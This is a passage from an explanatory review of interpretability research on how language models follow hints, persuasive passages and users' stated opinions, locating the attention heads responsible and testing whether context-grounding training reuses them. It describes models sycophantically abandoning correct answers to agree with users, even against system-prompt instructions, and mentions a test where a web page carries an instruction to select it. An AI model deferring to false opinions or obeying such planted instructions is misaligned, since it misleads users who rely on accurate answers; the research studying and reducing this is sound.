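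The researchers then patched the eight most effective heads together on held-out changed answers, although they had also used a few of the Llama ones to select the heads. This restored the right answer in 92% of cases in Llama-3.1-8B, 85% in Qwen-2.5-7B and 69% in Gemma-2-9B. Random sets of eight heads restored at most 8%. In Gemma-2-2B, seven heads restored 80%, but only for hints that suggest an answer directly. The effect was spread across more heads in Qwen-2.5-14B, where eight heads restored 44% and sixteen restored 58%.

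The table describes the four hints and shows a stricter test of whether they share heads. For each hint, the researchers chose eight heads using only the other three, then patched those heads on the left-out hint. The last two columns give the percentage of changed answers that became right again. Patching random heads corrected 1% to 6% on average.

| Hint | What the prompt adds | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
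|---|---|---|---|
| Suggested answer | The user says which option they think is right | 90 | 75 |
| Prior commitment | A made-up earlier answer, attributed to the model | 98 | 60 |
| Distractor fact | An irrelevant fact about a wrong option | 81 | 69 |
| Wrong example | The same question earlier, with a wrong answer | 93 | 69 |

There is little evidence that readers pick up the hint and pass it to writers, as the labels suggest. Gupta and colleagues tested this route only in Gemma-2-2b. Patching three readers reversed 17 of 76 changed answers, but only 1 when the writers' outputs were held fixed. Patching three random heads from the same layers reversed 10, and 3 with the writers fixed, so the writers also pass on changes from other heads.

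A reader may also attend to the letter B because the model is about to answer B. Even without a hint, when the model went on to choose a particular wrong letter, readers in two of the models attended most to that letter 22% to 47% of the time, compared with 4% when the model answered correctly. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) gives another example of attention without a causal role. When the prompt described a sycophantic persona, head 26.12 shifted its attention more than any other head, but removing that head barely changed the output.

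### Persuasion changes which option a head copies

Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026) studied longer hints in *How LLMs Are Persuaded*. These hints were passages that argued for a wrong option by appealing to logic, authority or emotion. They tested four instruction-tuned models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. The system prompt told the models not to let the user's arguments or confidence determine the answer, but persuasion still turned 34% to 63% of correct answers into wrong ones.

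In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, restoring the output of head 17.24 from the run without persuasion raised the right option's probability by 47 percentage points on average. The next most effective head raised it by 12. When the researchers restored only the attention pattern of 17.24 and left its value vectors as they were, the probability still rose by 42 points. Persuasion therefore acts on this head mainly by changing where it attends. They describe three steps:

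1. Heads in earlier layers attend to key words in the persuasive passage and change the vectors at the answer options.
2. This changes each option's value along one direction in the residual stream. Head 17.24 attends most to the option with the highest value.
3. The head copies that option to the final position.

Sun and colleagues tested the second step by setting the value along this direction by hand, which moved the models toward whichever option the researchers chose. For the first step, they replaced the key words with anonymous placeholders and patched attention outputs between the two versions of the prompt. The largest effects came from layers somewhat before the copying head, and they mostly disappeared when the researchers held that head's attention fixed.

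The head's output falls into four clusters, one for each option, and successful persuasion moves it from one cluster to another. The model seems to switch options abruptly rather than gradually losing confidence in the right one. The switch may look more abrupt than it usually is, because the analysis left out cases where the two leading options had nearly equal probabilities.

The most important heads, 17.24 in Llama and 18.19 in OLMo-2-7B, are the same ones that Gupta and colleagues found with short hints, although one study used Llama-3 and the other its successor, Llama-3.1. Sun and colleagues measured the critical direction after each option's text. If 17.24 attends there instead of to the option's letter, that would explain why it counts as a writer in one paper and as a head that copies what it attends to in the other.

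### An opinion arrives before the answer

A head that helps change the answer could carry the user's opinion, or it could output whatever answer the model has reached. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) separates these roles with an additional prompt that contains no opinion but swaps the letters of two options, so the right answer changes from D to B. A head that matters only when the user gives an opinion probably carries that opinion, while a head that matters in both cases helps select an answer.

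In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, patching the whole vector at the final position before layer 17 had almost no effect on the swapped-letter prompts, but on the prompts with an opinion it began to change the answer around layer 12. The opinion therefore reaches the final position by a relative depth of about 0.38, several layers before the model selects an option.

The four strongest early heads carry most of this signal. Chen and colleagues selected cases where the model always agreed with the wrong opinion, and patching these four heads reduced agreement from 100% to 13.5%. In Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, the signal was spread across more heads, and patching ten heads left agreement at 18.6% and 23.0%.

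These opinion heads seem to carry a pointer to the user's preferred answer, similar to the pointers to list items found in an earlier experiment. Inserting an opinion head's output into an unrelated question raised the probability of the original wrong answer only about one-fifth as much as inserting an answer-selecting head's output did. The opinion heads also failed the usual tests for induction heads, and their output did not copy repeated tokens.

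Eight of the ten strongest heads stayed the same when the model wrote a free answer, when the opinion came in a second turn, and when the user described the answer without using any of its words (hydrogen as "the lightest and most abundant element"). Only four stayed the same when the user just asked "Are you sure?" Several of the heads specific to this challenge encode the model's original answer. Chen and colleagues conclude that these heads suppress that answer, although decoding an answer from a head does not by itself show that the head suppresses it.

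Gupta and colleagues found that patching the components they call readers and writers reversed 75% of the cases in which Gemma-2-2b changed its answer after a challenge. In Llama-3.1-8B, patching reversed only 44%, below their preset threshold of 50%, and the whole effect came from the writers.

The difference between carrying an opinion and selecting an answer also complicates the claim that four kinds of hint share one circuit. The main writer head in Llama, 17.24, is in the first layer where Chen and colleagues found answer selection. Any hint that changes the chosen letter has to change the output of the answer-selecting heads, so patching those heads could restore the right answer however the hint entered. The four kinds of hint may therefore share some heads only because they all end in a choice of letter. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the heads they identified may overlap with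 general answer-selecting heads.

This could explain why their circuit plays only a modest role in free-form answers. On open trivia questions where the user states a wrong belief, patching the circuit reversed 15.6% of changed answers in Gemma-2-2b, compared with 1.3% to 7.1% for random sets. In Llama-3.1-8B it reversed 4 of 56, only one more than the best random set, while patching the Llama writers alone reversed 10. These results are compatible with the overlap of eight opinion heads on free-form questions, because the overlap measures whether the same early heads rank highest, and patching measures how many answers a fixed set of heads can restore.

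### Copying wrong labels from examples

One of the four hints is a wrong answer in an earlier example. Researchers had found heads that copy such answers several years earlier. Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, gave models up to 40 labelled examples in which every label was wrong in a consistent way. For example, all vegetables might be labelled "sport". The model then had to classify a new item, such as "beet".

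The logit lens extracts a prediction from each layer of a model. In GPT-J, an older base model with 28 layers, accuracy was similar with right and wrong examples in the prompt until around layer 14. After that, accuracy fell when the examples were wrong. With wrong examples, the full model averaged 37.4% over 14 datasets. Removing all attention heads after layer 16 raised this to 47.6%, while removing the feed-forward blocks there raised it only to 38.0%. The same test gave a smaller gain in GPT-2 XL and none in GPT-NeoX-20B.

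To find the heads responsible, Halawi and colleagues scored where each head attends when the model is about to label the new item:

score = attention to labels of same-class examples − (attention to labels of other examples) / (number of labels − 1)

Suppose there are three possible labels and the new item is "beet". A head that puts 0.6 of its attention on the labels of earlier vegetables and 0.2 on the other labels scores 0.6 − 0.2/2 = 0.5. High-scoring heads appear mostly in the second half of the network. The researchers call them false induction heads because they find similar earlier examples and copy their wrong labels.

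Removing the five highest-scoring heads in GPT-J, about 1% of the total, closed an average of 38.9% of the accuracy gap between prompts with right examples and prompts with wrong ones. It had little effect when the examples were right. The heads also make the labels they attend to more likely in the output. On average, they raised the logit of the wrong label by 6.5 more than the logit of the right one, compared with −0.04 for random heads. The researchers chose the heads using only a toy dataset, so the behaviour carries over to other tasks.

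More than half of the gap remained. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) identified two more groups of heads that help process false examples, one of which consists of previous-token heads. GPT-J was not instruction-tuned, so at least this kind of hint-following does not require instruction tuning.

### Base models follow hints in plain text

Gupta and colleagues found that four of six base models answered only 11% to 16% of questions correctly in chat format, where a template marks each turn as the user's or the assistant's. Base models also rarely follow hints in this format. A direct comparison with assistants therefore seems to support the common view that sycophancy comes from the training that turns a base model into an assistant, but those four models had few right answers to abandon.

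The table shows the percentage of correct answers that each model changed after a hint. Within each format, it includes only questions that both the base model and its tuned version answered correctly without the hint.

| Model | Base, chat format | Tuned, chat format | Base, plain text | Tuned, plain text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2b | 0.0 | 62.2 | 69.9 | 62.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.0 | 37.3 | 70.5 | 25.1 |
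| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.0 | 47.5 | 75.1 | 58.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 45.9 | 14.5 | 50.8 | 19.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 20.5 | 14.8 | 24.8 | 7.8 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 19.4 | 77.4 | 33.1 | 43.0 |

In plain text, tuning significantly reduced hint-following in four of the six models. Tuning increased hint-following in OLMo-2-7B, but the increase was no longer significant when scored from the text the model wrote instead of the logits of the option letters.

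Two other results suggest that the heads exist before tuning. Gupta and colleagues copied the base model's query and output weights for the readers and writers into a tuned version of Llama. The tuned model then chose the hinted option 81% to 82% of the time, compared with 80% before. Chen and colleagues found that seven of the ten strongest opinion heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct were also among the ten strongest in its base model, as were nine of ten answer-selecting heads.

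Chen and colleagues also report that tuning more than doubled the average effect of the opinion heads, from 0.051 to 0.116 on a scale where 1 means fully restoring the original answer. The effect of the answer-selecting heads hardly changed. But the base model's prompts were plain text and the tuned model's prompts used a chat template, so the format may account for part of the increase.

### How little it takes in chat format

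Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama-3.1-8B base model on about 200 ordinary assistant examples that contained no hints. They then tested it in chat format on questions where hints had misled Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The fine-tuned model chose the hinted option 86% to 94% of the time, depending on which examples it was trained on. Without fine-tuning, the base model did so about 22% of the time on similar questions. A model fine-tuned on the full set of 939,000 examples did so 80% of the time.

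Training on computer code had almost the same effect (81% to 91%), although the code examples do not show a user's opinion influencing an answer. Patching the eight heads from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reversed 54% to 73% of the changed answers after training on assistant examples and 37% to 58% after training on code. The simplest explanation is that the base model learns to answer questions in chat format and then follows hints there as it already did in plain text. Hint-following can therefore be a side effect of tuning that does not target following the context.

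Examples in the prompt can partly replace fine-tuning. The researchers placed eight ordinary dialogue turns before the question, formatted either with chat roles or as plain question-and-answer pairs. The table shows results for the Llama-3.1-8B base model on 383 questions with hints. Susceptibility is the average increase in the hinted option's probability.

| Prompt | Correct without the hint | Susceptibility |
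|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 48% | 0.31 |
| Chat format, nothing before the question | 3% | 0.06 |
| Chat format, eight turns with roles | 25% | 0.14 |
| Chat format, same text without roles | 14% | 0.04 |

The model answered some questions correctly with both versions of the eight turns, with and without roles. On these questions, it followed the hint in 19 of 41 cases when the turns had roles and in none when they didn't. The wording was the same, so the roles made the difference. But the 41 cases come from only 11 questions, and the researchers did not plan this comparison in advance. The difference was smaller in Gemma-2-2b, which followed the hint in 7 of 42 cases with roles and in none without them.

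The roles alone may not be enough. In a test with turns where a user states a wrong fact, the base model almost never gave either the right answer or the hinted one, so the result was inconclusive.

### Swapping attention between training stages

After supervised fine-tuning, many models go through two more stages. The first is direct preference optimisation (DPO), in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The final stage is reinforcement learning (RL), which in the models studied here rewards answers that a program can check. Gupta and colleagues compared models before and after RL in two families with public checkpoints, Tulu-3 (built on Llama-3.1) and OLMo-2.

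Susceptibility rose in 12 of 13 comparisons, 11 of them significant after correction for multiple tests. The increases were modest, ranging from 0.009 to 0.116. The exception was the 70-billion-parameter Tulu model, whose weights barely changed in this stage.

To test whether attention explains the rise, they ran the DPO and RL versions on the same prompt and recorded their attention weights. They then reran one version with the other's weights in six layers just below the lowest reader head. Everything else in the model stayed the same. The measure is

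*M* = (susceptibility after the swap − original susceptibility) / (other version's susceptibility − original susceptibility)

*M* is the fraction of the gap between the DPO and RL versions that the swap closes. For example, if a hint raises the wrong option's probability by 0.40 in the DPO version and 0.46 in the RL version, and the swap changes the DPO version's increase to 0.44, then *M* is 0.04/0.06, or 0.67. When the hint suggested an answer, *M* was 0.72 and 0.73 for the two directions of the swap in Tulu-3-8B, and 0.61 and 0.62 in OLMo-2-7B. Answers to questions without hints stayed correct after the swap.

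The control results are less clear. The researchers required in advance that the six layers move more than twice as much of the difference as any control set. Tulu did not meet this criterion, because two random sets that included layer 17, which contains the main writer, moved 63% and 74%. The researchers then drew 20 new random sets for each family that excluded layer 17 and the reader layers, all of which moved less than 30%. This makes general disruption an unlikely explanation. However, they discovered the role of layer 17 using the same questions, so the second test is not fully independent.

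Another preset rule failed in a test with two new kinds of hint. In the three cases with a measurable difference, the swap moved 48% to 78% of it, but one control in Tulu reached 47%, above the limit of 30%. The paper lists 13 preset rules that the results did not meet. One of them concerns the reader heads. Adjusting attention to the hint only in these heads moved none of the difference in Tulu and about 37% in OLMo.

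The six layers are at relative depths of 0.31 to 0.47 in Tulu and 0.38 to 0.53 in OLMo. Much of the change made by the final stage is therefore in layers before the readers, which fits Sun and colleagues' account, in which earlier heads redirect a later one.

### A model's own earlier answers

The prior-commitment hint gives the model a false earlier answer to the same question. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, tested whether an answer also affects a different question about the same thing. A conversation might ask whether chess is a sport, insert "Yes" or "No" as the model's reply, and then ask whether chess is physically demanding. The two versions differ in exactly one token:

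coupling = log-odds of "Yes" after a first "Yes" − log-odds of "Yes" after a first "No"

Positive coupling means that the first answer makes the same answer to the second question more likely. Across 22 models with 0.5 to 73 billion parameters, coupling was often negative. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, only 19% of question pairs had positive coupling, so an earlier "Yes" usually made the next "Yes" less likely.

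In every model, the effect depended on a single direction in the residual stream. Removing it over a band of layers left at most 17% of the coupling, while removing a random direction left at least 75% in the instruction-tuned models. Of the heads that respond to this direction, the ten most important accounted for the whole effect in the base models and the three smallest tuned models, but only 28% to 40% of it in models with 70 to 72 billion parameters. Small circuits found in 8-billion-parameter models may therefore be more spread out in larger ones.

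The system prompt could also reverse what the same heads do. With a prompt to answer as a survey respondent, 12% of pairs had positive coupling in Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. With a prompt describing a helpful assistant, 81% did, and the ten heads that mattered most under the survey prompt counteracted the effect. This is an extreme case, since the important heads stayed broadly similar in the five other models Armstrong compared. The experiment also used inserted answers and only yes-or-no questions.

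### The cost of damping attention to hints

If attention carries the hint, weakening attention to it should reduce the hint's influence. Gupta and colleagues multiplied the attention weight on the hint's tokens by a constant in every layer, before the softmax. In Gemma-2-2b, a hint suggesting a wrong answer raised the share of responses giving that answer from 14% to 84%. Multiplying by 0.1 lowered the share to 31%, which removed 75% of the hint's effect.

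Damping also removed nearly the same share of the benefit from correct hints. Accuracy was 98% with a correct hint, 67% after damping and 57% with the hint fully blocked, so damping removed 76% of the gain. In a smaller test on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it removed 85% of the harm and 60% of the benefit. The method reduces the influence of the user's hint whether or not it is right, and someone has to identify the hint first.

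Sun and colleagues tried a more selective correction. They trained a small change to the keys of the copying heads so that these heads would favour the right option over the one the passage argued for. Accuracy under persuasion rose by 12 to 41 percentage points, and the models kept at least 95% of their correct answers to prompts without persuasion. In a second task, the models had to choose the best of four web pages, one of which contained an instruction to select it. Even when no page contained such an instruction, the correction changed 18% to 32% of choices.

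Letting the model reason before it answers requires no change to its attention, but it helps mainly when the model can work out the answer. In Tulu-3-8B, reasoning first reduced the share of answers changed by a hint from 84% to 10% on arithmetic problems, but only from 92% to 64% on knowledge questions.

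## Whether training for context-following builds new components

Models can learn to follow hints as a side effect of training on ordinary conversations, but developers also deliberately train them to answer from the text they receive. A model's design fixes its number of attention heads, so this training could either give existing heads new functions or make the model rely more on heads that already carry the prompt's answer. If heads gain new functions, a search for the important heads should find different ones after training. If the model relies more on the heads it already used, the search should find the same ones before and after, and strengthening their signal should produce some of the improvement without this training.

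Gupta and Gupta (2026), in *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, tested whether training for context-following builds new components. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct in nine ways and compared each trained model with the original. Five variants used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes eight answers to each question and becomes more likely to write those that a program scores above the group's average. Three used supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce a given answer, and one used direct preference optimization (DPO) on pairs of answers.

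### How much each kind of training helped

The DPO pairs come from ConFiQA, a dataset by Bi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Context-DPO*. Its passages describe real people and places, with one or more facts changed. Each question has a faithful response, which follows the changed passage, and a stubborn one, which gives the real fact. If *P* is a response's probability in the model during training and *P₀* is its probability in the starting model, DPO minimises

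loss = −log logistic(β × margin)

margin = log [*P*(faithful) / *P₀*(faithful)] − log [*P*(stubborn) / *P₀*(stubborn)]

The logistic function turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Gupta and Gupta set β to 0.5. Before training, the margin is 0 and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the faithful response and halves that of the stubborn one, the margin rises to 1.39 and the loss falls to 0.41.

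DPO therefore penalises the remembered answer directly, while supervised fine-tuning only promotes the faithful one. This may explain why Bi and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning on the faithful responses raised Llama-2-7B-chat's rate of context answers only from 61.5% to 63.2%, while DPO raised it to 92.3%.

To measure grounding, Gupta and Gupta used a test with two passes over the CounterFact dataset:

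1. The starting model completes statements such as "The capital of Poland is" with no other context. The researchers keep the 1,089 statements, out of 4,000, that it completes correctly.
2. Each model completes the same statements after a false version, as in "The capital of Poland is London. The capital of Poland is".

The update rate is the share of context answers among all answers that match either the context or memory. Every variant gets the same 1,089 statements, so training can't change which questions count.

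| Method | What the training rewards or shows | Update rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Starting model | 0.558 |
| Reinforcement learning | Right answers to ordinary questions | 0.569 |
| Reinforcement learning | The same, with a prompt that stresses evidence | 0.595 |
| Reinforcement learning | Right answers and right citations | 0.563 |
| Reinforcement learning | Answers that the context makes more likely | 0.577 |
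| Reinforcement learning | The false answer in the context | 0.566 |
| Supervised | Ordinary questions without conflicts | 0.583 |
| Supervised | Conflicts, ordinary questions and irrelevant passages | 0.602 |
| Supervised | Mostly conflicts (78%) | 0.620 |
| DPO | Faithful responses over stubborn ones | 0.646 |

Over four training runs with different random seeds, the best reinforcement learning variant gained an average of only 0.017, which is compatible with no effect. DPO gained 0.092. Training mostly on conflicts gained 0.063, but training on ordinary questions alone produced some of that gain, and the conflicts added about 0.044.

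DPO raised the update rate on ConFiQA by between 0.36 and 0.60 in five models from three families, to at least 0.94 in each. ConFiQA's questions resemble the ones the models trained on. On FaithEval, a multiple-choice test with false passages, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's rate rose only from 0.684 to 0.716. Much of DPO's effect therefore seems specific to passages like those in its training data.

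Reinforcement learning did improve the rewarded behavior, raising the score on HotpotQA, a set of questions with supporting documents, from 0.442 to 0.563 in the first variant. The grounding gains may have been small because, for 61% of the training questions, the model's eight answers all earned the same reward, so it had nothing to learn from them. Gupta and Gupta first fine-tuned the model on 200 examples so that it would produce context answers more often, but the share of context answers hardly changed, and reinforcement learning then raised it by only 0.001. They cite other experiments that improved grounding by rewarding the use of evidence, so the result applies only to these variants.

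### The same heads before and after

Gupta and Gupta searched for the heads responsible for context answers by ablating each of the starting model's 336 heads in turn and measuring how much the context answer's lead over the remembered answer fell. They repeated the full search in six of the trained variants. In each variant, 7 or 8 of the top 8 heads were also in the starting model's top 8, whereas two random sets of eight would share 0.2 heads on average. In the 3-billion-parameter version, the top 8 were the same in the starting model and all four trained variants they searched.

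High overlap could mean only that some heads matter for everything, as Li and Subramani's comparisons of unrelated tasks suggest. Gupta and Gupta therefore ran the same search on a matched task that requires recalling facts, and its top 8 heads included none of the conflict heads. They also ablated each set on both tasks:

| Heads removed | Fall in the answer's lead, conflict task | Fall in the answer's lead, recall task |
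|---|---|---|
| Top 8 for conflicts | 6.76 logits | 0.35 logits |
| Top 8 for recall | 1.90 logits | 6.79 logits |

Removing the conflict heads reversed the preferred answer in 84% of conflict prompts and in fewer than 1% of recall prompts. Removing the recall heads was less selective, since it also weakened context answers.

The overlap is just as high in the variants that barely improved. Both reinforcement learning variants that were searched kept all eight heads, and DPO kept seven. The set of important heads is evidently stable under training, but this alone doesn't show that the heads produced DPO's gain.

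Most of these heads are in early and middle layers, not late ones. The top eight are in layers 2, 6, 8, 13, 14, 15 (two heads) and 27 of 28, so seven of them are at a relative depth of 0.54 or less. The dominant one, head 8.3, is at 0.29. In the 3-billion-parameter model, two of the eight are in layer 5 of 36 and the other six are in layers 19 to 24.

Only one of the eight heads in the smaller model is among its ten strongest induction heads, and the two most important rank 188th and 333rd of 336 by induction score. This is surprising because the test repeats a sentence word for word, and induction should work best on exact repetition. The ablations measure total effects, so an early head such as 8.3 may influence what later heads copy without copying anything itself.

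A method based on direct contributions selected different components. When Gupta and Gupta looked for the components that write most strongly toward context answers at layer 21, they found components in layers 19 to 21, none of them among the top 8 heads. When they used layer 15 instead, the selected components were in layers 10 to 15. In this model, the apparent location of the writing components therefore depended on which layer the researchers examined. Removing random sets often weakened the signal at least as much as removing the components selected at layer 21, while removing the top 8 heads weakened it more than removing any of 100 random sets.

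### A direction measured before training

The stronger evidence for reuse comes from a direction in the residual stream. Minder and colleagues found their context-or-memory direction with the help of a fine-tuned model, but Gupta and Gupta needed only the starting model. They took its vectors at the final position after layer 21 and computed

*d* = average vector when the model follows the context − average vector when it follows memory

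The trained models' own directions, computed the same way, had cosine similarities of 0.915 to 0.984 with *d*. In the first fifth of DPO training, the update rate on ConFiQA rose from 0.577 to 0.932, about 92% of the total gain. The direction hardly changed over the whole run.

They then added or subtracted a multiple of *d* while the models answered ConFiQA questions, and counted the share of all known questions that received only the context's answer. The update rate would have been misleading because it leaves out answers that match neither source, which an intervention can make more common. Correcting for this omission changed one estimated fall from 0.040 to 0.162.

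Subtracting *d* from the DPO model lowered its share of context answers to 0.425, compared with 0.701 for random directions of the same length. In the model trained mostly on conflicts, the figures were 0.267 and 0.672. The effect was smaller in larger Qwen models, and in Llama-3.2-3B it appeared at layer 15 but not at layer 21.

These results show that the trained models still depend on *d*, but they don't show that training worked by strengthening it. The direction also affects the starting model, so subtracting it could cancel an improvement that arose some other way. The fall to 0.267 suggests that subtraction removed more than the gain, because the starting model gave the context's answer to 0.467 of its own known questions. Applying the same subtraction to the starting model would give a baseline for how much of the fall is unrelated to training.

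Adding *d* to the starting model is a better test of whether the direction can produce the gain. Of 137 questions, the starting model gave the context's answer to 64 and the DPO model to 104. Adding *d* to the starting model raised its number to 78, so it recovered

(78 − 64) / (104 − 64) = 35%

of the gain. This was the largest dose that passed the checks for side effects, which covered changes in the model's next-token probabilities and its scores on two general knowledge and reasoning tests. A larger dose recovered 40% but changed the probabilities by more than the limit. Random directions had no such effect.

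Rewording the prompt worked almost as well. When the prompt attributed the passage to Bob and asked for the answer in Bob's opinion, the starting model gave the context's answer to 76 of the questions. The model could therefore already use the passage, and either an instruction or an intervention could bring out part of that ability. This direction leaves most of DPO's gain unexplained. The rest could come from other existing signals, better use of the same heads, or something new.

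### Limits of the nine-variant comparison

The starting model had already gone through instruction tuning, so "pre-existing" here means that the heads and the direction existed before this training. They could have developed during the earlier tuning. Gupta and colleagues did find heads that carry hints in base models, but they studied different models and a different task.

The automatic scoring is also weak. It checks only whether an answer contains the expected words, so it can count a passing mention as the model's answer. On 400 outputs, its agreement with a language model judge was moderate (a kappa of 0.51, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). One of the researchers labelled 100 outputs without seeing either verdict, and agreed with the judge on 78 and with the word-matching score on 53. These 100 included many disputed cases by design, so the figures exaggerate the problem.

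DPO still improved grounding when the judge did the scoring. The share of context answers rose from 45% to 61% on CounterFact and from 46% to 70% on ConFiQA. The comparisons for supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning rely on word matching alone, and their differences are small enough for scoring errors to matter.

All the models have at most 7 billion parameters, and the researchers ran each intervention on only one trained copy of a model. The nine variants differ in data and amount of training as well as in method. DPO used 4,500 conflict pairs, while most of the reinforcement learning variants had no conflicts in their training data, so DPO's larger gain doesn't show that it is the better method.

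### Entity tracking in a model without instruction tuning

In an earlier experiment, reported in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) started with a base model, LLaMA-7B. They gave it descriptions of seven boxes with randomly chosen letters and objects, such as "The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q", and asked it to complete "Box F contains the".

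Path patching identified a circuit of 72 heads in four groups:

1. Structure readers (5 heads, layers 8 to 12 of 32) work at an earlier mention of the box's letter and collect information about that part of the text.
2. Position detectors (20 heads, layers 1 to 13) work at the letter in the question and determine where the right object is in the list.
3. Position transmitters (7 heads, layers 11 to 19) bring that position to the end of the prompt.
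4. Value fetchers (40 heads, layers 14 to 29) use it to attend to "apple" and copy it.

The position works like the pointers that Gur-Arieh and colleagues found in lists of people and foods.

Prakash and colleagues then ran three fine-tuned versions of LLaMA-7B using only these 72 heads, replacing each remaining head's output with its average. Chance accuracy on the task is 0.14.

| Model | Fine-tuned on | Accuracy, all heads | Accuracy, original 72 heads |
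|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | Nothing | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Vicuna-7B | User conversations | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, small added weights | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, all weights | 0.82 | 0.72 |

The base model's circuit gave 88% to 97% of the fine-tuned models' accuracy, while random circuits of the same size gave almost none. Arithmetic training made the models better at tracking objects in boxes, even though it did not include that task.

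The original heads don't account for the whole improvement. A new search in each of the arithmetic models found a circuit of 175 heads. Prakash and colleagues describe it as roughly containing the original one, but in Goat-7B only 54 of the original 72 heads reappeared in the same group. But the additional heads may not have been new to the task. When the researchers ran the base model with only Goat's 175 heads, its accuracy rose from 0.66 to 0.77. Either the extra heads could already help before fine-tuning, or some of the removed heads had been interfering.

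To find what had improved, the researchers ran the base model, LLaMA-7B, and a fine-tuned model on the same prompt and copied the outputs of heads in the fine-tuned model into the base model. Copying the value fetchers' outputs was enough to bring the base model up to the fine-tuned models' accuracy, and copying the position transmitters' outputs also helped considerably. The base model could use these outputs directly, so fine-tuning had kept the encoding of the information compatible. The value fetchers may have improved only because they received clearer position information from earlier heads, since copying their outputs also copies the effects of everything before them.

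### Training that seems to add heads or connections

Studies may be more likely to find that training reuses existing heads when the model can already do the task. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, therefore fine-tuned models on mathematical tasks that the models initially did badly. In Pythia-1.4B, the circuit's components stayed fairly similar, but its connections changed at two to three times the rate of the components. Counting shared heads would miss this rewiring, and Gupta and Gupta's search did not examine connections.

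Some of the difference comes from the method. The researchers select the strongest 5% of connections, and a component stays in the circuit as long as one of its many connections does. The connections can therefore change while the list of components stays nearly the same.

Training for long written reasoning is the clearest apparent exception. Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, extracted circuits from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B every 100 steps while it trained on worked mathematics solutions. Supervised fine-tuning steadily added many heads to the starting circuit, mostly in the middle and later layers. Removing about ten of them sharply reduced scores on every test. Reinforcement learning added far fewer heads, and many of those later dropped out.

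This is good evidence that the trained model depends on those heads, but weaker evidence that they acquired a new function. To find the starting model's circuit, Park and colleagues used text in that model's style as the normal input and text in the reasoning model's style as the altered input. They reversed the two for the trained model. Some heads may appear in only one circuit because the two searches tested different behaviour. Long reasoning also involves much more than taking an answer from the prompt, so these results don't contradict the evidence from conflicts and boxes.

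A head can also seem new because its score has just crossed the threshold for being counted. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training*, tracked retrieval heads in Hunyuan-A13B, a model with 80 billion parameters, during another 200 billion tokens of pretraining on mostly long documents. The number of retrieval heads rose, and so did the average score of the heads that qualified at the start. The model's score on the needle-in-a-haystack test reached 100% after about 50 billion tokens, but the probability it gave to the right answers kept improving until about 150 billion.

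### How reliance on context changes during training

If the model can already take answers from the prompt, the training data may determine how often it does so, and more training does not necessarily make it do so more often. In *Context-Parametric Inversion*, Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on TULU, a general instruction dataset, and tested it on passages that contradict what it had already learned. The share of answers it took from the passages rose from 30% to 60% early in training and then fell to about 35%, while its scores on standard tests kept improving. The same rise and fall occurred in Pythia and Mistral models and with two other datasets.

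Goyal and colleagues trace the fall to two kinds of training example. In the first, the passage contains information the model lacks, such as which instrument someone called Emmy played. In the second, the passage repeats a fact the model has already memorized, such as that Einstein played the violin. The first kind produces larger errors early on, so it dominates training and trains the model to use the passage. Once those errors shrink, the second kind dominates, and the model can reduce its remaining errors on these examples by relying more on memorized facts.

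They prove that this happens in a simplified one-layer transformer. In a larger Llama model, average attention to the passage also rose and then fell, although they don't claim that this shift in attention caused the change in answers. Removing the training examples that had no passage did not prevent the fall. This supports the explanation, because the Einstein examples remained.

Training also changes which passages a model follows. *Emergence of Context Characteristics Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (Wangsajaya, Yu and Augenstein, 2026) compared four Llama and OLMo-2 models after each stage of post-training. After supervised fine-tuning, the models were more likely to follow passages that were short, fluent and similar in wording to the question. (The abstract gives the opposite result for length, but the results and conclusion both report a preference for shorter passages.) In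 Llama-3.2-1B, the only model tracked step by step, accuracy on conflicting passages stayed at around 80% to 90% throughout, even as the model became more selective about which passages it used.

DPO reversed these preferences in Llama-3.2-1B but strengthened the preference for similar wording in Llama-3.1-8B. Wangsajaya and colleagues attribute this to the training pairs. In the 8B model's data, the preferred answers shared noticeably more words with the question than the rejected ones did. The gap was about a quarter as large in the 1B model's data. The models also differ in size, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the pairs. The pattern was also less consistent on a fact-checking task. The final reinforcement learning stage mostly kept the direction DPO had set.

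Two other experiments support the idea that data and format matter. *Instruction Tuning with and without Context* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues) found that models trained on examples with passages attended more to the supplied text and relied less on parametric memory. *On the Loss of Context Awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) found that instruction-tuned models became worse at using supplied text when the prompt used the chat template.

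## Whether the same components serve different tasks

The heads that matter most for a task often stay the same through further training, but a model may still use different heads for different tasks. Some results suggest that it reuses the same ones. In GPT-2 Medium, naming a person and naming a colour shared 78% of their most important heads, and in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct a set of eight heads could undo most of the changes caused by four kinds of hint. If a few heads ground answers on every task, a developer could monitor those heads everywhere instead of searching for a new set for each task.

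### Four meanings of "shared"

Researchers use the word "shared" for four different findings:

- **Overlap:** separate searches on two tasks return the same heads.
- **Same job:** a head does the same thing in both tasks, such as copying the word it attends to.
- **Common need:** removing the heads makes the model worse at both tasks.
- **Selective need:** removing the heads leaves unrelated tasks intact.

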